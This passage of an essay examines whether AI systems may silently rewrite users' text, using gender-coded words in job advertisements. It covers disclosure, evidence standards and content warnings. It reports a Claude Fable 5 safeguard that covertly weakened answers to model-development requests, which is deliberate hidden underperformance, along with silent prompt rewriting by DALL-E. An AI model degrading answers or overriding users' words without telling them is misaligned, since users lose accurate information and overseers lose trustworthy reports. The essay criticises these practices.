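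Hidden changes can mislead researchers too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, the safeguards interrupted Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an average score of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Because the switches were visible, testers could tell which model produced each result. If a layer silently edited job advertisements, researchers studying how employers write would be measuring the layer's edits along with the employers' wording.

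Job applicants also have an interest in the edit, since they may rely on a description that is no longer true. Telling the employer gives someone who knows the job a chance to correct the text before applicants read it, though it doesn't inform the applicants directly.

### Training a preference and editing a draft

Defenders of silent rewriting can also point out that training shapes every word a model writes, and no developer lists all the preferences that result. If a developer may train a model to prefer "motivated", it seems arbitrary to require that users be told when a later component substitutes the same word.

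Models do have such preferences. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models from Meta, Google and Mistral. They took 527 sentences from the "About Me" pages of personal websites and wrote three versions of each, with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral noun, such as "fireman", "firewoman" and "firefighter". They asked the models to revise each version for a friend, and indicated the friend's gender or pronouns in nine ways. Each model received 527 × 3 × 9 = 14,229 prompts.

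All four models, with no separate layer making the changes, replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with a neutral term. But they did so unevenly. In one example, a model kept "fireman" when the prompt only used a friend's pronoun, but changed it to "firefighter" when the prompt declared the same pronouns. Stating the friend's gender, rather than only using a pronoun, multiplied the odds of a revision by e^1.01 ≈ 2.7 for Google's Gemma and by e^2.81 ≈ 17 for GPT-4o. The models were also more likely to revise feminine nouns in stereotypically masculine contexts, but showed no matching tendency for masculine nouns in feminine contexts.

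Watson and colleagues counted the themes in the reasons the models gave for their revisions. The table covers cases where a model replaced the noun with some other neutral wording, such as "outdoor enthusiast".

| Theme of the reason | When removing a gendered noun | When removing a neutral noun |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 29% | 6% |
| Modern | 11% | 5% |
| Professional | 10% | 12% |
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
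| Natural | 4% | 8% |

A model might thus give inclusiveness as its reason for removing "outdoorsman" and naturalness as its reason for removing "outdoorsperson". The reasons also depended on the gender of the person described. When models replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one, 58% of the reasons mentioned inclusiveness if the prompt described the friend as nonbinary, compared with 43% if it described the friend as a woman or a man. Professionalism was mentioned in 4% and 19% of the reasons, respectively.

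A notice that lists the old and new words would be more reliable than an explanation that a model generates each time. A model can give different reasons for the same kind of edit, and the experiment did not test whether the stated reasons were related to the cause of the edit. The operator knows why it adopted the rule, so it could write the reason once.

The study is limited as evidence about job advertisements because its prompts were artificial, its sentences were in English and came disproportionately from North American authors, and its nouns were explicitly gendered. It does not estimate how often models remove words like "competitive".

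The argument from training does not distinguish between choosing words for a draft and editing the finished draft. If an employer asks for an advertisement for a salesperson and says nothing else, the model has to choose some adjectives, and its training leads it to prefer "motivated". If she dislikes the result, she can ask for "competitive", and the model will usually comply. A layer that edits the finished draft would remove "competitive" even though she had asked for it. The layer also has both versions, so it can easily show her the difference, whereas a developer could not list everything that training changed.

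Whether the software departs from words the user wrote or requested matters more than whether the change comes from training or from a separate editing layer. If the employer pastes in her own advertisement and asks only for spelling corrections, a model that also replaces "competitive" has silently rewritten her text, even though no separate layer was involved. Conversely, a layer that changes an adjective the model picked freely does little that different training could not have done. In the salesperson example, the software departs from the employer's request because she asked for a "competitive" salesperson. If she had left the choice open, a general statement about the system's house style would probably have been enough.

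### Four products that changed requests or answers

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is the closest precedent, because it altered users' requests to counter stereotypes. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a "technique" for producing more diverse images when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. The announcement did not mention adding words to prompts.

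Users worked out for themselves that DALL-E 2 was changing their prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his unfinished sentence. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, choosing race and gender with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

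OpenAI disclosed much more about the next version in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which explains that ChatGPT rewrites requests before they reach the image model, partly to describe people in more varied ways. OpenAI concedes that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

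OpenAI also scored several versions of the rewriting by how closely they followed its own "idealized behavior". The original instructions scored 60.8, and the highest-scoring version, which used a second model to rewrite the prompt again, scored 77.1. OpenAI released a simpler version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Like a gendered-word count, the score measures how well the rewriting follows the operator's rule, not whether users get the picture they wanted.

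Google's Gemini made the same kind of mistake more publicly. In February 2024, three weeks after launching image generation in Gemini, Google stopped the feature from depicting people. Users had shared historically inaccurate results, including people of color in German uniforms from the Second World War. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, blames tuning meant to show a range of people, which "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He does not say whether the tuning acted on the model or on users' prompts.

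Gemini's users could see that the pictures were wrong, and Google responded within weeks. A layer that wrongly replaced "competitive" with "motivated" would make the same error of ignoring context, but the error could last for years because "motivated" looks normal in a job advertisement.

OpenAI changed which model answered some ChatGPT messages. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The software developer Manton Reece (2025), who welcomed the plan, quotes OpenAI as saying it would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, after strong reactions from users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. He added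 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI announced the practice in advance but left users to ask about individual messages, and a person who suspects nothing won't ask. A reasonable argument for discretion is that a notice that software has detected distress could upset someone further, but a notice could give the model's name without mentioning the user's state of mind.

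Claude Fable 5 is the most direct comparison because Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026 with both visible and hidden safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It promised to tell users each time this happened, and expected it to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

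Anthropic described a further safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models, only in the 319-page system card and not in the announcement. The original passage, which Willison quotes, stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 itself would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken its answers by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or retraining a small set of parameters. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

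Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling the measure "secret sabotage" and the researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried about academic research, especially because the measure was secret. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that developers using the model's API would receive a reason.

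Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new, visible safeguards, so some people with harmless requests would get a weaker model. But they would know, because under Anthropic's current arrangement the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The user can also turn off automatic switching. Anthropic's revised system card reports that early prototypes of the hidden approach caused repeated reasoning failures. A user who met such a failure in a released product could not have traced it to the safeguard.

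| Product | What the company changed | General information | Notice in the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Users' prompts | Announced the aim, not the added words | None |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Diversity of people in images | Explained the tuning after it failed | None described |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Model answering sensitive messages | Announced in advance | When the user asked |
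| Fable 5 at launch, model-development requests | Quality of the answer | In the system card | None |
| Fable 5 after the reversal | Model answering the request | In the system card and help pages | Automatic |

These cases became known because users noticed something strange or the company published a description, so they can't show how common silent changes are.

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The 2025 editions say that, by default, models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A model that replaced "competitive" and presented the advertisement as what the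 employer had asked for would arguably break the rule against withholding information.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be honest and to avoid deceptive actions. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is holding back, and it should not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. This rule fits the original Fable 5 safeguard better than it fits a rewritten advertisement, which may be just as well written as the first draft. The general requirement of honesty is more relevant to the advertisement.

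A rewriting layer can fall outside both documents, because they set rules for the model and the layer is separate software. In the salesperson example, the model did what the employer asked and the layer changed the result afterward. Similarly, Anthropic asked Claude not to give weaker answers without telling the user, then built a safeguard for Fable 5 that produced such answers. The removed passage, which thezvi quotes at greater length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included a promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". A user would have had no way to learn that the model could have given a better answer.

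An employer has good grounds to expect the whole product to meet the standard that its developer sets for the model, because she receives the same altered text whether the model or the company decided to alter it. There is a reason to be stricter with models than with the companies that run them, but it matters more to the developer than to the employer. If a model deceives users on its own initiative, nobody has authorized the deception, and the model may deceive its developer as well. When a company decides to deceive users, the people responsible can explain or reverse the decision.

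### Whether Article 50 requires disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's main transparency duties for systems that talk to people or generate content. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as their start date. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the required marks, but did not propose changing which edits the duty covers.

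Several of its duties could seem relevant to a rewriting layer. First, a provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or places it on the market, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. An employer who asks a chatbot for an advertisement already knows they are dealing with AI.

Providers must also mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated text in a form that machines can detect. Such a mark would show that AI produced the advertisement, but not that a layer had replaced "competitive" with "motivated". The duty does not apply to systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. If an employer submitted her own advertisement and the layer changed one word, the provider could rely on this exception. She might reply that the word described how the job works, so removing it substantially changed the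 meaning. Even if she won that argument, the provider would have to add only the general mark.

An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. An ordinary job advertisement probably falls outside this category. The duty also does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The employer would normally take that responsibility for a job advertisement, and could review the final text carefully without learning what the layer had removed.

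Article 50 therefore does not appear to require an operator to disclose individual word changes, so it is of little help to an employer who was not told about them. Silent rewriting may still violate contract law or rules against misleading business practices.

### Whether the operator could defend the edit openly

Writers on nudging have faced a similar problem. A nudge steers people toward a choice without forbidding the others, for example by placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in 2008, proposed that nudges should satisfy the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. They thought it was a good guide for private organizations too.

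A silent edit gives the employer less freedom than a nudge does. Someone who walks past the fruit in a cafeteria can still take the cake, but an employer can't reject an edit they don't know about. The AI rewriting layer should therefore face at least as strict a test as a nudge.

An honest operator would tell the employer roughly that it replaced "competitive" because women in some experiments, most of which used far more heavily coded text, found such jobs slightly less appealing. It would add that it expects women's share of her applicants to rise by zero to one percentage point, has no evidence about the effect on whom she hires, and did not check whether her sales staff compete. These reasons could justify suggesting the change, but making it against her explicit request is much harder to defend, particularly if she pays by commission.

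The principle also counts against hiding edits on the grounds that people reject labelled corrections. An operator that hides an edit because employers would refuse it is unwilling to defend the edit to the people it affects, so the edit fails the test. Secrecy can pass the test when it is aimed at fraudsters. For example, a bank can publicly defend not revealing exactly what triggers its fraud alerts, because honest customers benefit from that secrecy.

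The principle requires only that someone could defend a policy, so an operator could convince itself that its policy qualifies and still tell nobody. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished between announcing that one uses a certain type of nudge and making each instance recognizable to the person it affects. Anthropic announced the original Fable 5 safeguard but didn't make each instance recognizable, and it gave up the policy within about a day of people reading it. Public anger doesn't prove that a policy is wrong, and some of the critics were researchers whose own work the policy might have restricted. But Anthropic itself concluded that users should be able to see its safeguards and know the reasons for them.

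With only a general disclosure, an employer would know that the system sometimes replaces gender-coded words in job advertisements. To correct a mistake, she needs to know that it replaced "competitive" in her advertisement. The system could show the old word beside the new one, give a one-sentence reason and let her restore the original with a click. If she found these notices tiresome, she could turn them off, giving the system permission to make later edits without showing her.

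## How much evidence should be required

An edit can be useless or wrong even if the employer is told about it, so disclosure does not settle whether the operator should make it. The most permissive standard would let the operator act on plausible evidence whenever acting takes little effort or money. Replacing a word takes almost none, so a few suggestive experiments would be enough under this standard.

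The strictest answer is to require field trials first, as drug regulators do. The heart drugs in the CAST trial had a plausible mechanism and improved the surrogate outcome, yet patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. A less strict option is a graded standard, which requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, when the change reaches more people, when it is hard to undo, and when the people affected don't know about it.

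Behavioral scientists argued over much the same choice in 2020, when governments wanted their advice on the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Readiness levels and the replies

In April 2020, Van Bavel and 41 other academics published recommendations for the pandemic based on behavioral science. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) replied in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* that much of the field was not ready to guide policy. Most studies in their own area, social and personality psychology, recruit students in rich Western countries and rely on questionnaires that researchers seldom link to behavior. Estimates are often so imprecise that they barely rule out trivial effects, and independent replications are rare. All of these criticisms apply to the 2011 experiments on job advertisements.

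IJzerman and colleagues proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", modeled on the scale that NASA uses to judge whether a technology is ready to fly.

| Level | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Define the problem with the people who would use the solution |
| 2 | Ask people in the target setting how local conditions might matter |
| 3 | Review the existing evidence systematically and check it for bias |
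| 4 | Check that the materials and measurements are valid in the target setting |
| 5 | Consider benefits and harms with local experts |
| 6 | Estimate the effect in a pilot sample |
| 7 | Test how the effect varies across low-stakes settings |
| 8 | Do the same in higher-stakes settings |
| 9 | Apply the finding in the real setting and keep evaluating it |

IJzerman and colleagues describe advice at level 3 or below as an educated guess, and reserve confidence for level 7, where researchers have tested and replicated findings in representative settings. Research on coded words has not followed these levels in order. The investment firm's edited advertisement resembles a level 6 pilot, but there appears to be no finished meta-analysis (level 3), and the German decoders classify different words as masculine (level 4). IJzerman and colleagues warn that a level 6 study is of little use when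 the earlier evidence is weak, so by their scale the advice to remove such words is still an educated guess.

Two replies defended the use of behavioral science. In *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19* (Springer Nature Communities), the head of a team that does behavioral research for governments argues that NASA can postpone a launch until it is confident, but policymakers often can't wait. Their decisions also depend on values, timing and public acceptance, which a scale for evidence does not measure. The point about values applies to job advertisements too. A trial can show whether changing a word brings in more female applicants, but not whether an employer ought to want more.

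In Springer Nature Communities' *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, Białek, Kowal and a colleague make the fuller case for acting on imperfect evidence. Unlike a rocket, which either flies or doesn't, a behavioral intervention can work a little, and even a small effect may be worthwhile. A government in a crisis will do something anyway, so the intervention should be compared with what the government would otherwise do, which is probably to follow somebody's intuition. They also argue that failed interventions rarely backfire. In a set of 194 replications of psychological research, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1.

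How much evidence should be required depends mostly on how urgent the decision is. The public needed some guidance on masks in 2020, but there is no such urgency to rewrite other people's job advertisements. Even Białek and Kowal condemn jumping to conclusions from a single experiment.

Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2024), in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, split the 2020 paper's recommendations into 19 claims and had 72 reviewers assess 747 articles. The reviewers worked in two teams, one drawn from the 2020 paper's authors and the other independent. Both teams found support for 16 claims. They rated ten of those effects as small, five as medium and one as large, and found no claim whose effect was consistently the opposite of the one predicted.

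That is a respectable record, but it is less encouraging for a rewriting layer. One of the 19 claims recommended a change of wording, from "social distancing" to "physical distancing", because the older term might suggest cutting off meaningful contact. The reviewers found eight articles on the subject, but none offered direct evidence. The change sounds sensible, as replacing "competitive" does, but apparently nobody had tested whether it affected what people did.

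Messages that appealed to social consensus had small positive effects in surveys and online experiments, but a field study did not reproduce them. More than 400 of the 518 studies that the reviewers rated took place online or in laboratories. Ruggeri and colleagues recommend following surveys with field research, which is close in practice to what IJzerman and colleagues wanted.

The review also covers only one paper's claims. Collins (2023), in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic*, praises its thoroughness but objects to treating it as a vindication of the whole field. He points to Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the review. In February 2020, Sunstein wrote that many people were more scared of the virus than they had reason to be. Four weeks later he was arguing for great caution. The 19 claims did not include advice of this kind, so the reviewers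 could not count it as a failure.

Ruggeri accepts that evidence can be graded. He and James Green, NASA's chief scientist, led a group that proposed its own five-tier scale, which runs from theory to replicated impact (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, *Scientists Introduce Rating System to Assess Quality of Evidence for Policy*). The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is still in the lower tiers, which depends partly on how often such evidence turns out to be right.

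### How often published findings hold up

The best current answer comes from SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of social and behavioral science, according to Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in April, reports the program's replication results. Teams repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They tested only positive findings, and most of the repeat studies were large enough that they would almost always detect the original effect.

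| Result of the repeat study | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Significant, in the original direction | 49.3% |
| No significant effect | 40.4% |
| Significant, in the opposite direction | 9.7% |

The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.52 and 0.20. If the effects of coded words on women's ratings in 2011 (d of 0.24 to 0.42) shrank by the same proportion, they would fall to between 0.10 and 0.18. Those effects were for text with far more coded words than a real advertisement contains.

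A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, because the repeat study may have differed in an important way. The success rate also depends on how success is judged, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen methods, with a median of 49%. About half is still a fair starting estimate of the chance that a published positive result will replicate if nobody has yet repeated the study.

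These figures also weaken the claim that interventions seldom backfire. In the SCORE replications, results in the original direction outnumbered reversals by only about 5 to 1. A rewriting layer can also do harm without a reversal. If women don't care about the word "competitive", removing it won't change their interest in the job, but it may delete a true statement about how the sales team works.

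### Smaller effects in government trials

Effects can also shrink between a researcher's experiment and routine use. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with every suitable trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioral interventions for governments. Typical nudges were simplified letters, reminders and comparisons with other people's behavior.

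| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | About 505,000 | More than 23 million |
| Median participants per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect on take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The average effect in the government trials was about a sixth of the average in journals. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if a journal prefers significant results, the small trials it publishes will mostly overestimate the effect. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about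 a 10% chance of being published.

The two sets tested different nudges, so the one-to-six ratio can't be used to correct the result of any particular study. As a rough guide, though, a sixth of the investment firm's 4-point gain would be about 0.7 points, which is within the range of zero to one point that the other evidence on coded words suggests. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) also cites inconsistent results across trials and disappointing effects at scale as reasons for growing doubt about behavioral interventions.

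Experts who know the published literature tend to overestimate effects. Before the results came out, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure, while the median among nudge practitioners was 1.95.

The government trials may understate the problem for a system that rewrites job advertisements. DellaVigna and Linos say that expanding these nudges raised no question of how one person's treatment affects everyone else. But a rewritten advertisement competes with others for the same applicants, so any spillovers would add to the shrinkage they measured.

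### Updating on a positive study and a null

Bayes' rule shows how far a single study should move an operator's opinion. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the operator gives a 30% chance to the claim that removing coded words has a worthwhile effect. One study then finds the effect. If the effect is real, the study had a 50% chance of detecting it (its power). If there is no effect, it had a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability that the effect is real becomes

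(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 0.81.

A larger study with 90% power then finds nothing. That would happen 10% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if it weren't, so the probability falls to

(0.81 × 0.10) / (0.81 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31.

The operator's estimate is now almost the same as it was at the start. Someone who read only the first study would still have an estimate of 0.81, which may be why much hiring advice relies on the 2011 experiments.

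Selective reporting lowers both figures. Suppose five teams run the first study independently and the operator hears only that at least one of them found an effect. That would happen about 97% of the time if the effect were real (1 − 0.5⁵), but also about 23% of the time if it weren't (1 − 0.95⁵), so the report is much weaker evidence than a positive result from a single team.

| Studies behind the positive report | After the positive report | After the later null |
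|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The same arithmetic applies if one team checks five independent outcomes and reports only a significant one. Readers rarely know which row of the table applies to a given finding. The SCORE success rate of about one half measures something different from these probabilities, but it suggests that the first row is too optimistic for a typical published finding.

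The null result deserves as much scrutiny as the positive one. Castilla and Rho's experiment had only about 15% power to detect a difference of 4 percentage points, assuming half of the women applied. A null result from such a study would lower the probability only from 0.81 to 0.79. Their platform data were not randomized, so no simple formula gives the weight they should receive. An operator also should not combine studies of different claims as if they tested the same one, because women's ratings of an advertisement bear on premise 1, while a null result for applications bears on premise 3.

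### What a cheap edit can cost

To decide what to do, an operator needs to consider how likely the edit is to work and compare the gain if it works with the loss if it is wrong. The next example is also illustrative, with deliberately simple values.

Each advertisement draws 50 applicants. If the edit works, it raises women's share by one percentage point, which is half a woman per advertisement, and each additional woman counts as 1 unit of benefit. But 2% of the edits misdescribe the job, and each of the 50 people who apply for a misdescribed job loses 0.2 units in wasted effort, or 10 units in all. If p is the probability that the edit works, the expected value of a silent edit is

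0.5p − 0.02 × 10 = 0.5p − 0.2.

With a visible suggestion, the employer decides. Suppose she accepts 80% of the sound suggestions and rejects 60% of the mistaken ones, and that reading the notice costs her 0.02 units. The expected value is then

0.8 × 0.5p − 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.4p − 0.1.

The table uses the probabilities from the Bayesian example and adds a lower error rate for comparison.

| Chance that the edit works | Edits that misdescribe the job | Silent edit | Visible suggestion |
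|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2% | −0.045 | +0.024 |
| 0.81 | 2% | +0.205 | +0.224 |
| 0.31 | 1% | +0.055 | +0.064 |
| 0.81 | 1% | +0.305 | +0.264 |

The cheap-edit argument fails in the first row. The edit costs the operator nothing, but its mistakes harm applicants, and the harm outweighs the benefit. Across a million advertisements, the silent edit would lose 45,000 units, while the suggestion would gain 24,000. Applying a bad rule to more advertisements increases the harm because it repeats the same mistake.

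In the second row, the silent edit is better than doing nothing, but the suggestion is better than both. At a 2% error rate, the silent edit is never better than the suggestion. Even if the edit were certain to attract women, the two options would tie at 0.3.

In the last row, however, only 1% of edits are mistaken, and the silent edit has the higher value once p exceeds 0.4. The choice therefore depends on an error rate that nobody appears to have measured for job advertisements, and an operator that assumes a low rate is assuming its conclusion. The calculation also leaves out two considerations that count against the silent edit, namely the error reports that a visible notice makes possible and any objection to secrecy itself.

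DellaVigna and Linos rightly note that a nudge with a marginal cost near zero can be a good investment even if its effect is small. But a rewrite that fails to achieve its purpose still changes how the job is described, whereas a failed reminder letter mostly has no effect on its reader.

### A graded standard

The example gives a rule for how sure an operator should be. An intervention beats doing nothing when

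p > (expected harm from mistakes + other costs) / (expected benefit if it works).

At a 2% error rate, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 for the silent edit and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for the visible suggestion. Higher stakes can raise or lower the threshold. A system answering someone who may be in danger tonight can act on weaker evidence because acting could matter so much, while a severe penalty for error calls for stronger evidence. Disclosing the edit and making it easy to undo lower the threshold because users catch some of the mistakes. Editing more advertisements doesn't change the threshold for each one, but it multiplies the total loss from a wrong decision, could cause spillovers and makes a trial easier to justify.

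These considerations lead to four levels of proof. The last column applies them to coded words in job advertisements.

| What the system does | Evidence needed first | Coded words at present |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a word that the user left open | A plausible reason and no sign of harm | Sufficient |
| Suggests a change | A randomized experiment pointing the right way, which the notice describes honestly | Sufficient |
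| Makes the change, shows it and lets the user undo it | Independent replication with realistic text, and a measured error rate | Partial replications, no error rate |
| Makes the change silently | Repeated randomized field trials of applications and hires, with harms and spillovers measured, plus a good reason for secrecy | Missing almost entirely |

The first level is low because the model has to pick some word. If the employer has expressed no preference, choosing "motivated" over "competitive" doesn't override any choice she made, and the 2011 experiments are enough reason to lean toward it.

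The same experiments also justify a suggestion, provided that the notice describes them accurately. It could read "Some studies found that women rate such jobs slightly lower", but "This word puts women off applying" would exaggerate the findings.

An automatic edit with an undo button requires stronger evidence, because many people leave defaults alone. He and Kang's survey experiment used a realistic advertisement and neutral replacements, but the effect appeared only among women who identified strongly with their gender. A second team would need to replicate that effect, and someone would need to measure how often the replacements misdescribe a job. Both studies would be inexpensive, so this standard is achievable.

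The evidence is much further from justifying silent rewriting. The only randomized trial of coded words that recorded applications found no significant effect, and no randomized trial of these words has measured hires or spillovers. A trial that compared whole markets and tracked hires could provide most of the missing evidence. Silent rewriting would also need a reason for secrecy, which a trial could not provide, and there doesn't seem to be one in this case.

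IJzerman and colleagues want evaluation to continue even at level 9. By the same standard, an operator should withdraw a suggestion if a good trial shows that it achieves nothing. Otherwise, products would keep suggestions based on whichever findings came first.

### A second case: content warnings

A standard built around one example may fit only that example, so it is useful to test it on content warnings, also called trigger warnings, for which the evidence is quite different. These warnings tell readers that upcoming material may be distressing, so that they can prepare or avoid it. Suppose an AI system adds a line such as "Content warning: violence" to a short story a user asked it to write.

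Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined all the experiments they could find. Warnings did not affect educational outcomes or how people felt about negative material once they saw it, but they reliably increased unpleasant feelings beforehand. Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* gives the figures from the 2022 version, which covered 12 research reports.

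| Outcome | Effect of a warning (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional response to the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Distress before seeing the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Comprehension | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The first interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a trivial reduction in distress, while most null results on job advertisements are too imprecise to rule out larger effects. The size of the increase in distress beforehand is less certain. If feelings follow a bell curve, the central estimate implies that about 67% of people who get a warning would feel worse than the average person who doesn't.

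Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a later study of everyday life, in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, often out of curiosity, and people with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have looked without a warning. The minority who turned away may also be the people the warnings are for.

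*How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hannah Willems and colleagues randomly gave 143 healthy adults a detailed warning, a vague one or only an age restriction before a violent film. Neither warning reduced anxiety. Over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. This finding needs replication because each group had fewer than 50 people. In *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, a conference abstract covering two studies, Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude that warnings are most beneficial when they specify both the content and the likely emotional reactions.

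Under the graded standard, an operator clearly should not add warnings automatically to reduce distress, or suggest them with the claim that they protect readers. The short, vague kind of warning that a machine would most easily attach to everything had the worst result in the Willems experiment.

But readers may want a warning for other reasons. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, surveyed 198 students in Germany. Most expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand, and only 31% thought it would soften their own reaction to the material. Even so, 83% wanted warnings before potentially upsetting content. Perhaps they prefer to know what is coming, and measuring distress can't show that they are wrong to want that. Trials can test other supposed benefits, such as showing students that their teacher cares. *Sending Signals* (2025)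 reports substantial evidence that trigger warnings had no overall effect on students' perceptions.

The system could offer the user a specific content note, described as information about the story. Offering it needs little evidence beyond the note's accuracy and the fact that many readers want one.

The case also shows that the standard restrains skeptics. An operator who had read the meta-analysis might build a layer that silently deletes content warnings from users' texts. The operator would have better evidence for this than exists for removing "competitive", because the null results are precise and the finding that warnings cause distress beforehand has been replicated. But a teacher who writes a warning may know that one of her students was recently attacked. The layer would overrule her without telling her, based on averages that contain no information about that student, so it fails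 for the same reason as the silent rewriting of job advertisements.

### Whether demanding trials protects the status quo

The best objection to all this is that it demands evidence for changes but not for existing wording. No employer ran a trial before writing "competitive" and "dominant" in job advertisements. Under this standard, bad habits survive by default and continue to harm the women they put off. Białek and Kowal argue more generally that critics should compare an intervention with the realistic alternative, not with certainty. The demand for more research can also go on forever, because somebody can always ask for another study.

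The objection is right when the model has to choose the words itself. No wording is neutral by default in that case, so the lowest level of the standard requires only a plausible reason.

That argument is much weaker when the employer has already chosen her wording. She knows how her sales team works and the operator doesn't, so her choice is more than an untested habit. The standard also leaves her free to drop "competitive" today without waiting for a trial, and the system may suggest that she do so. Only an operator that wants to overrule her without telling her has to meet the heavy burden of evidence.

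Waiting also does less harm than the objection implies, since visible suggestions can go ahead during a trial. A platform with a million advertisements a year would run 250,000 during a three-month trial. On the assumptions of the earlier example, and if the edit works, using suggestions instead of silent edits on those advertisements would forgo about 25,000 applications from women. It would also prevent 3,000 misdescribed jobs from reaching 150,000 applicants.

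The trial does not have to be a pretext for delay. Detecting a one-point gain between two wordings takes about 4,600 advertisements under moderate assumptions, roughly as many as employers created with Indeed's generator every six hours in 2024. An operator can also publish in advance what result would lead it to adopt the edit, so that nobody can demand stronger evidence afterward.

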